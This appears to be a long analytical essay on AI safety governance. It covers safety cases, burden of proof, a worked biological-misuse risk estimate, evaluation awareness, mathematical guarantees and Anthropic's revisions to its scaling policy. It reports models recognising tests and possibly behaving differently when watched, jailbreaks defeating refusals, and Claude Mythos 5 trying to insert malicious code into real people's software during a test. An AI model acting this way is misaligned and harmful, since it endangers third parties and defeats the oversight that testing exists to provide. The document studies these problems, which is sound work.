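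SNS's *How Close Is Mirror Life Really?* (2026), a newsletter article, calls Zhu the only leading researcher in the field who did not sign the warning. That claim may be unreliable, since the article names the wrong journal for the warning, and declining to sign does not imply a plan to build a mirror organism. In his own article, Zhu says he has joined more than a dozen other investigators in committing to prevent the creation of anything, mirror or ordinary, that could endanger health or the environment. But he writes of preventing "certain harmful mirror-image organisms", which would allow one that scientists judged harmless.

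Kalra and colleagues put China first in their strategy, published on 31 July 2026. They want the United States to seek collective restraint with other scientific powers through open collaboration and shared risk assessments, and to promise not to develop mirror life even if it suspects another country of doing so. It would also work with allies and scientists on monitoring and reducing the incentives to develop it. They oppose secrecy because the materials and skills exist around the world and hidden programmes could provoke a competition that everyone should want to avoid.

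Part of this strategy conflicts with the July 2026 policy, which forbids federal funding for life sciences research in "countries of concern", including China. American and Chinese scientists could still share results on, for example, how immune systems respond to mirror molecules. But the US government could not pay for experiments in China, even safety studies that both sides needed.

A second RAND paper, *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), estimated in November that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years. If it takes 10 years, the White House science office will have to review its policy at least twice before then, by 2030 and again by 2034.

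## What an AI developer could show before training continues

Nobody can examine a mirror bacterium, so both sides of that dispute have to argue from substitutes. An AI developer is in a similar position only until training starts. Before then, it has no model to test, so it can offer only a forecast of the model's abilities and a plan to test them at checkpoints during training. As training proceeds, the evidence improves, but the model also becomes more capable, so its theft or escape could do more harm.

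Forecasts come mostly from smaller models. A developer trains several of these with different amounts of computing power, measures how their results improve, and extends the trend to the planned size. This works fairly well for a model's average error in predicting text. It is less reliable for particular skills, such as breaking into computers, which may improve slowly for a while and then quickly.

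Checkpoints make up for some of this uncertainty. Suppose a developer has decided to stop if the model scores 70 on a test of dangerous skills, and expects the score to rise by 10 points each time the total computing power doubles. If the model scores 55 at a checkpoint, the developer could allow one more doubling but not two, because one should take the score to about 65 and two to about 75. If smaller models have sometimes gained 20 points in one doubling, even one could take the score past 70, so the next checkpoint has to come sooner.

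The plan should also include a draft of the safety argument the developer expects to make at the end. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends writing this draft while designing the model, because it shows early where evidence is missing. The paper notes that nuclear regulators commonly comment on such drafts.

### Affirmative safety

In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil and colleagues (2024) describe what it might mean to put the burden of proof on AI developers. A regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk, and developers would have to show that their work stayed below it, not just that there was no clear evidence of danger.

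They suggest, only as illustrations, risk limits of 1 in 100,000 for a major security threat from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. They do not specify whether a limit covers one year or a model's whole life, or one model or all of them. If 20 models each carried a risk of 1 in 100,000, the total risk would be about 1 in 5,000.

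The technical evidence could be of three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from testing what the model does, including when testers try to provoke it. Cognitive evidence comes from studying the model's internal workings, using methods called interpretability. Developmental evidence concerns the training process, and could include a proof that a training method always produces a model with some safe property. Wasil and colleagues would also ask whether the company could respond to an emergency, how well it protects the model from theft, and how seriously its staff take safety.

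One proposed test of cognitive evidence, which concerns how a model works internally, is to train perhaps 100 models. Some would always follow instructions, while the others would do so only when they detected monitoring. Researchers would choose inputs on which all the models behave identically, so the developer would have to identify the deceptive ones from their internals alone. A developer who could do this reliably would have evidence that ordinary testing cannot provide. In 2024, however, Wasil and colleagues knew of no finding about model internals that could meaningfully strengthen a case for safety.

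They also count it against a system if its developers do not understand how part of it works. Doctors were less strict about general anaesthetics, which they used for generations without fully understanding them because they could see how patients responded. That was reasonable, since the drug's failures were visible and affected one patient at a time. Observing how an AI model responds is less reassuring, because the model might behave differently when nobody is testing it.

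### The parts of a safety case

The usual way to present such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues trace the practice to industries such as energy and transport, where companies once showed safety by following fixed design rules. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules did not make companies think about everything that could go wrong. With a safety case, the company chooses its own methods but must explain why the result is safe. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the company persuades them otherwise.

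A safety case has four parts:

- The objectives define "safe enough". In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths has to stay below 1 in 10 million per year.
- The arguments divide each objective into smaller claims that together imply it.
- The evidence supports those claims. It might include test results, expert judgment or records of how the company trained the model.
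- The scope sets out when the case applies, including who may use the model and which safeguards are on. It should also allow for improvements after release, since users find better ways to prompt a model and build software around it. If the model improves more than the case allows for, the developer has to write a new one.

Safety cases have critics in the older industries too. Buhl and colleagues report complaints that safety cases give false assurance, because a good one is very hard to write or review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

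### Inability, safeguards and good behaviour

The simplest argument is that the model could not do the harm even if someone wanted it to. *Safety cases for frontier AI* calls this an inability argument and expects early safety cases to rely on it. Testers cannot ask a model to help with a real attack, so they use proxy tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that a model that does badly on tasks resembling what an attacker would need probably lacks the dangerous ability. Testers have to try hard to get good results from the model, because a poor result might reflect poor prompting or a model that held back. The argument also no longer holds once models do well on the tasks.

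A developer whose model has dangerous abilities can argue instead that safeguards would stop anyone from using them. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and some add filters that screen both questions and answers. If the worry is that the model itself will act harmfully, the safeguard may be a second AI system that watches the model and can interrupt it. These measures can fail. Users have repeatedly found phrasings, known as jailbreaks, that get round a model's refusals. Monitoring may also be getting harder. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour were weakening.

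The last main argument is that the model has the ability and opportunity to cause harm but no tendency to do so. This argument matters most for risks such as a model deceiving its developers or escaping their control. It is less useful against misuse, because a model without this tendency can still answer a question whose purpose it has misunderstood. The evidence is mostly a record of good behaviour, which is hard to interpret if the model can recognise a test. Developers might also rely on other AI systems' assessments of the model, but they would then need evidence that those systems are trustworthy.

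### A worked case: biological misuse

Suppose a developer has paused training to test a model and wants to show that finishing and releasing it would add no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a catastrophic biological attack. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the claims fit together.

| Step | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At most 100 people a year would seriously attempt an attack with the model's help | Security services' assessments, expert judgment |
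| 2 | Without the model, each would have at most a 1-in-a-million chance of success | The record of past attempts, expert judgment |
| 3 (weakest) | With the model's full help, that chance would at most triple | Tests of the model, trials in which people use it |
| 4 | Safeguards would deny this help to at least 95% of those people | Paid testers' attempts to get round the safeguards, monitoring after release |

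Tripling a chance adds twice the original amount, so the added risk is 100 × 1/1,000,000 × 2 × 0.05, or exactly 1 in 100,000. If every claim is true, the case barely succeeds.

The first two claims are partly guesswork, but they are much the same for every developer, they change slowly, and a government could help with secret information. The third is the weakest because the developer has to establish it again for each new model. The developer also has to connect a test score to what a person could do in a laboratory. If the model made success 30 times as likely instead of three times, the added risk would be about 1 in 7,000.

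The fourth claim depends on how quickly the developer can respond when someone finds a way round the safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes this response time in its argument, with one month as a placeholder for how long a developer would need to notice and fix a problem. In the case above, one month with no working safeguards would raise the added risk for the year to about 2.6 in 100,000, more than double the limit.

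Multiplying the numbers assumes that the people the model would help most are no better than the others at evading its safeguards. The case also assumes that the model stays on the company's computers. Thieves could run a stolen copy without the safeguards, and the added risk would then be 1 in 5,000. Because someone could steal the model during training, the developer needs good security before the other evidence exists.

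### How the biology evidence came out

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, once relied on inability arguments about biology. In a February 2026 post about changes to its voluntary safety policy, it explained why it no longer could (Anthropic, 2026). Its models had learned enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it wrote that "we can no longer make a strong argument that risks are low". But passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risks were high, either. Anthropic had also supported a long trial with real laboratory work, but it called the results ambiguous and noted that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

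Anthropic did not name the trial. It was probably the one published the same month in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, partly funded it. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet but no AI. The other could use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

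The study mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). On its own, this looks like good evidence that the models gave no useful help.

The trial is weak evidence because so few people in either group succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard sample-size formula, reliably distinguishing a 5% success rate from 10% would take about 430 people in each group, more than five times as many as they had.

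Other results suggested that AI helped somewhat. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, although no single difference was statistically significant, and got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Using a statistical model that combined the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

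Tests on a computer, which required no physical work, gave a very different result. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The two studies are compatible if AI is good at supplying knowledge but poor at teaching hands-on skills. A developer who had run only the computer tests might have greatly overestimated the danger, while the laboratory trial alone might have led them to miss how much knowledge the models could supply.

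The laboratory trial would have given some support to the third claim in the worked case, since even the top of its range is less than a tripling. But it tested the models of mid-2025. Two of the companies released newer models before the eight-week trial ended, and the results came out six months later. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants did not have to do.

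Without a reliable upper bound on how much the model helps, the safeguards have to stop a larger share of attempts. If the model might make success 30 times as likely, they would have to stop about 99.7% of attempts instead of 95%. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take roughly 870 independent, unsuccessful attempts to bypass them. Even that might not be enough, because real attackers can learn from each other's failures.

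In May 2025, Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards, including filters for dangerous biology, without having established that its models needed them. The developer bore part of the burden of proof, in that inconclusive evidence led it to add precautions but not to halt. Whether that was enough depends on how well the safeguards work, which is a separate question from how much biology the models know.

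### Models that suspect a test

Good behaviour in a test is useful evidence only if the model would behave the same way in real use. Many recent models mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on UK AISI's December findings, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases in one AISI test.

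Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 tests. The 3/n rule would normally put its rate of misbehaviour below about 0.3%. Now suppose the model suspected a test in 960 of them and would have behaved well in those however it usually behaves. Only the other 40 tests provide any information, and the bound rises to about 7.5%. This is the most pessimistic interpretation, because a model can suspect a test and still act as it usually would, but the tests alone cannot show which models do this.

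Other measures give lower figures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The 29% and 96% figures come from different tests, so they do not show a rise. More worryingly, the suspicion was most common in the scenarios that matter most for loss of control, such as those where a model might resist shutdown.

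It would be useful to know how often a model changes its behavior because it suspects it is being tested. Anthropic has tried to measure this using interpretability. Investigators looked for internal signs that Mythos 5.2 was treating a situation as a test, and a judge scored how closely those signs were connected to a choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts met the threshold for a connection, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers cannot correct the other safety results for the effect of the suspicion.

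In July 2026, during a UK AISI test of hacking skills, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into software maintained by real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models realised they were being tested.

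Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think the situation is simulated. That seems right, since Mythos 5 wrongly thought a situation was simulated when it involved real people. But good behaviour is only weak evidence of safety when the model suspects a test. Such tests can still help someone show that a model is dangerous, but they are much less useful to a developer trying to show that it is safe. Test awareness is therefore a much bigger problem when the developer has the burden of proof.

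More realistic tests would help. UK AISI has built one that imitates a coding assistant inside an AI company, and models suspect a test much less often there than in the standard version of the software it is based on. UK AISI has also compared these simulations with records of real work to find out which details reveal that they are tests. Developers could also test early checkpoints, since a less capable model is probably worse at recognising a test, although later training might change how it behaves. They could rely more on monitoring the model in use, as the Institute for Security and Technology recommends, but this more realistic evidence arrives only after the model could already do harm.

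### Mathematical guarantees

Some researchers want to avoid these problems by proving mathematically that an AI system is safe. David Dalrymple and colleagues, who call this "guaranteed safe AI", proposed a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that, if the world model is accurate, the AI will meet the specification. In a related proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, programs come with proofs that they meet stated requirements, and computers check these proofs before running the programs.

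Unlike a test, a proof covers every case the specification describes, including cases nobody thought to try, so a model cannot pass by recognising that it is being examined. Checking a proof is also much easier than finding one. Wasil and colleagues point out that people could verify a formal argument even if it was too complicated for them to understand. Developers could let an AI system they do not trust write the proof and have a simple, trusted program check it.

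However, the proof applies only to the world as the model describes it. In the formula used earlier for the particle collider, a perfect proof would reduce P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, to zero. It would not change the chance that the world model or the specification is wrong, or the chance of catastrophe if either is.

For simple machines that chance can be small. An engineer can specify that a drug pump must never deliver more than a certain dose per hour, and can describe the pump well enough to prove it. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give anyone significant help with a biological weapon. Whether an answer helps depends on what the reader already knows, what else they can find out, and whether their experiments would work. A complete world model would have to describe people and living cells. A developer could instead prove something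 narrower, for instance that the chatbot never outputs text from a fixed list, but a user could get the same information in other words.

Critics think the main obstacle is specifying the safety property to be proved, rather than proving it. Most results so far are narrow. For example, researchers can sometimes prove that a small change to an AI system's input will not change its output. When Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024, frontier models had few formal guarantees of any safety property.

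AI systems have recently become very good at mathematics, including proofs that a computer can check, which makes guaranteed safety more plausible in one respect. Wasil and colleagues divide the task into finding a statement that would be evidence of safety if true, and then proving it. AI can now do much more of the proving. It could probably also help verify ordinary software, such as the programs that keep a model isolated or protect it from theft, which would modestly strengthen a safety case.

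AI helps much less with the first part of the task, specifying what must be proved. In mathematics, the AI usually starts with a problem that someone has already stated precisely, but nobody has done that for "this model will not help cause a catastrophe". AI could suggest specifications, but people would still have to judge whether one captured what they cared about, because a proof checker cannot check that. The approach looks most promising for narrow uses with clear rules, such as balancing an electricity grid, whereas a frontier model is valuable largely because people can use it for almost anything.

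### If "proof" means a strong argument

Most people who want developers to prove that their models are safe want an argument strong enough to convince a sceptical expert, not a mathematical proof. A developer could probably have made such an argument for the models of 2023, which had few dangerous skills.

Opponents reply that, for the most capable models, the demand may still amount to a ban, because nobody yet knows what a sufficient argument would look like. Buhl and colleagues accept much of this. They think researchers do not yet know how to assure the safety of future models with significantly more dangerous abilities, and that learning how may take scientific breakthroughs. They conclude that developers should not deploy such models until an adequate safety case is possible. That position is consistent, but the wait could be long, and more effort by the developer might not end it.

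The standard is also open to interpretation, so two honest reviewers can read the same safety case and disagree about whether its argument is strong enough. A developer under commercial pressure may decide that hiring many testers who found nothing serious is enough. A critic who wants training to stop can always ask for another study. The laboratory trial could have supported either position, since it found no significant effect but was too small to rule one out.

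A regulator could leave less room to reinterpret the standard by settling matters such as the limit on risk, which tests count, and what happens if they are inconclusive before anyone sees the results. The developer in the worked case might agree in advance that if a trial cannot rule out a tripling, training stops until the safeguards have passed a harder test. In a field that changes this quickly, fixed requirements can go out of date and leave developers passing tests that no longer mean much. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to detailed rules for that reason, but they acknowledge that reviewers will sometimes approve inadequate cases.

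The other protection is review by someone independent of the developer, which is weak in current practice. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed part of Anthropic's own account of the risks from its models. The three reviewers work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and had only the company's report to go on. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication. It removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but outside readers have to take the underlying evidence largely on trust. Anthropic has since announced that independent evaluators will get more access.

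Developers can also deny access to government testers. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. Unlike the FDA with a new drug, the institute had no power to delay the release.

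## AI companies' promises to stop training

Most of the rules that could stop AI training are developers' own promises. A company usually promises that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company will either have a certain safeguard in place or stop training. People who disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can both support such a promise, because it requires little of the company until a model is close to having the dangerous ability. The promise works only if the company can tell when a model is that close, can build the safeguard in time, and will stop if the safeguard isn't ready.

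Anthropic made the first set of these promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) of September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) commentary by Williams and Freund. Some governments now require such frameworks. Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and in February 2026 it removed the promise to pause.

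### From a pause to a recommendation

The first RSP grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, with stricter levels for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to need the next level's safeguards before they were ready.

Anthropic was supposed to run fixed tests for early warning of danger each time a model's effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better training methods) grew fourfold, and at least every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model that barely passed would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. Its effective compute could then grow fourfold before the next test and still be a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

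Anthropic could not measure this buffer reliably. It admitted in a review of its first year that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the sixfold margin, and that some tests did not use basic techniques for getting a model's best performance. It judged that these lapses had posed minimal risk.

In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the fixed tests with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each capability threshold. Previously, training could continue unless a model did too well on a listed test. The new version put the burden of proof on Anthropic, so uncertainty counted against the company. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance might miss new risks or indicate danger too early. But the change also gave it more discretion, since it now chose the evidence as well as judging it.

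As models improved, it became harder to show that they were still below a capability threshold. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required judgments "more subjective than we would like". Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing their own goals. Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy and removed both the threshold and the requirement.

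Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demand for proof is among its recommendations for the industry. A developer whose models reach a threshold "should make a strong argument" that those models will not cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic does not promise to make one unless others do. Whatever its competitors do, it promises to keep its existing protections against biological and chemical misuse, publish regular reports on risk, and work towards a list of public safety goals.

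Williams and Freund describe the change as a new starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

### Whether a lone pause makes the world safer

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

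The argument depends on how much risk a careful company adds and how much more its competitors would add if it stopped training, and nobody has measured either. Suppose the careful company's models add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe and a careless competitor's add 5. If the careful company stops, its 2 points disappear, but the competitor may become more dangerous without the careful company's research and example. Stopping reduces the total risk only if the competitor's share rises by less than 2 points.

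A pause clause would apply when the company's own models had become unusually dangerous. If they now added 6 points of risk, continuing would be justified only if stopping would increase the risk from the competitor by at least 6 points. That is possible, since a leading company might have the most influence at that time. But Anthropic would need to show this with more than a general statement that others would race ahead.

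A company that continues training can also make its competitors move faster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a leading company can pull others towards better practices, partly because they compete for the same staff, but he concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Any company can argue against pausing while others continue. If they all accept that argument, none of them will stop, even if each would prefer that they all did.

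A company that stopped training for several years would probably lose its place at the frontier, while one that stopped for a few weeks might not. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted short delays in 2026, so competition does not rule out every pause. Anthropic's argument is much stronger against an open-ended promise to wait for safeguards that might never be ready than against a short pause.

### Ambiguous thresholds and unreachable safeguards

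In its post explaining version 3.0, Anthropic also wrote that it had found thresholds "far more ambiguous" than expected. Its main example was the inconclusive evidence about biology. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but such unclear evidence persuaded few people.

This is a good reason to stop relying on thresholds to persuade others, but a weaker reason to drop the pause, because the old policy already covered ambiguous evidence. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough from the threshold, it had to add the safeguards, as it did for biology in May 2025.

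A related and more convincing argument is that if crossing a threshold triggers a ruinous pause, the company has a strong incentive to decide that its models haven't crossed it. Williams and Freund report this as one of Anthropic's justifications. A less drastic promise might produce more honest assessments, but it would also do less when an assessment found that a model had crossed the threshold.

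Anthropic's remaining reason was that it might be unable to build the strictest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND described its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. But the new industry recommendations mostly call for something like SL4, one level lower, so RAND's statement does not show that the recommended standard cannot be met.

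A company can keep a promise not to train without a safeguard even if the safeguard is impossible to build, but the promise then becomes a ban on training. It has the same problem as any standard of proof that can't be met. Anthropic says it could have avoided this by defining the higher levels so they were easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

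Anthropic had presented the old RSP as a public promise not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Many people thought this promise was binding. Williams and Freund report complaints that Anthropic let people believe this. They also report that some people now trust Anthropic's other promises less.

The defence is that the promise always had exceptions. The first RSP allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then press the US government to regulate. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, adds in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic could always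 revise the policy. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the company had bound itself.

The promise was conditional because it had an escape clause, but Anthropic did not use that clause. Version 3.0 describes a situation in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, and then states that "this situation has not yet arisen". Anthropic changed the rule because it expected the exception to apply later. It can therefore defend the change only by citing its right to revise the promise at any time, and that right meant the promise was never very firm.

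Anthropic had already made a smaller change in May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the security standard so that the safeguards no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It argued that few employees could do this and that misuse was more likely to come from outsiders who bypassed its filters. The reasoning is plausible, but the timing shows that a company can change a requirement just as it comes into force.

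Williams and Freund initially reacted badly to version 3.0 but became more positive. They think the collective problem is real and had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, so they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep. They also value the new reports, which cover some models that only staff can use. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may copy the weaker promise without the reports. They add that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have persuaded others to act.

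### Defining automated research

Several of Anthropic's remaining promises depend on a single threshold for AI that automates AI research. The concern is that such a system could help build its successor, which would then help build another even faster, until people could no longer test each model before the next arrived. Anthropic has repeatedly redefined this threshold.

| Version | What counted as crossing the threshold |
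|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Two thresholds: fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, and dramatically accelerating progress |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | The same idea, clarified to mean faster progress in AI capabilities, not more productive researchers |
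| 3.4, July 2026 | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or a doubling of the pace of progress that plausibly comes largely from automation |

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it would grow 81-fold (nine times nine) in a year.

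To meet the threshold, progress must be twice as fast as both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has seen without such help. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old rate, but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace relative to the first baseline, but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic added the second baseline because it wants to detect research that keeps accelerating. That is a sensible aim, but it means AI could account for half of progress without the threshold being met.

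The pace is just as hard to measure. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, partly disagreed after seeing an unredacted copy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed.

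The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. In October, METR also made a broader assessment of Anthropic's research, using a somewhat different comparison, and estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Because that range includes values both below and above 2, it is unclear how to apply a rule that changes at exactly 2.

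On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared the threshold met in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market listing, quoted by Zinner. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had published an assessment of its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Under the policy, an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, so the two statements are compatible.

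In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, had predicted that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic had rewritten this threshold in July, a week before the date its August report covered. But in November it declared the threshold met before any released model had clearly crossed it. The declaration committed Anthropic to more monitoring, security research and testing, but did not by itself require it to stop anything. This gives some support to the argument that companies assess themselves more honestly when the result burdens them less.

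### When Anthropic would still have to wait

Version 3.4 contains three promises that depend on competitors. Two of them could still delay training, and both use the term "highly capable", which Anthropic defines as crossing the automated-research threshold.

| Situation | Promise | What would prevent it from applying |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay development and deployment until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Doubt about a competitor's progress |
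| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay until Anthropic's own protection is at least as good | One careless competitor, or too little evidence about any of them |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | A higher cost |

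Suppose Anthropic and four competitors are all close to building highly capable models, and one of those competitors is careless. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay would apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. Anthropic expected this situation when it rewrote the policy.

Uncertainty weakens the promises further. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each of the four competitors had strong safeguards, and the four judgments were independent, it would be only about 66% sure that all of them did, which is hardly strong evidence. Under these promises, training continues when the evidence is inconclusive, whereas under the affirmative case of 2024 inconclusive evidence meant more safeguards.

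Anthropic's promise to delay when it is in the lead can also end without any evidence of safety. The company must delay only while it believes it has a significant lead, so a competitor's progress would end the obligation just as a good safety argument would. This condition follows from the view that it does harm for one company to pause alone, but it means the promise is useful mainly as a way to use lead time the company already has.

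The November declaration also leaves it unclear whether the promises now apply. They refer to a highly capable *model*, but Anthropic declared the threshold met because of its expected pace of progress, without identifying a model that had crossed it. One could argue that the promises apply now if the other conditions hold, since Anthropic will "imminently develop" such a model, or that nothing applies until it names one. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. No version after 3.4 seems to have replaced this wording. When Zinner checked in mid-November, the latest entry on Anthropic's policy page was the August risk report. The company has promised a separate policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

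Anthropic stated explicitly in version 3.1 that it can pause in other circumstances, as any company already can. It writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer.

### Who checks the risk reports

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. In each report, it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and acknowledge significant risks even if other companies' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that competitors pose the same risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who choose most of the board, must also approve the report.

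That extra approval applies in the situation critics worry about most, when Anthropic thinks the danger is high and wants to continue because others will. It is a real check because the trustees could refuse. But the executives who want to continue also decide how much their argument for continuing depends on competitors.

Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers could not judge its conclusions. The trust can request a review at other times. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive an almost complete copy of the report and have 30 days to publish comments on it. They can criticise the company's reasoning but cannot delay a model.

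Anthropic obtained some reviews before the policy required them. One of them, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, found that the February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. A bad review has no set consequence, so its effect depends on whether staff, customers or governments respond.

The public may also see too little evidence to respond to. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the reviewers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but removing the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's.

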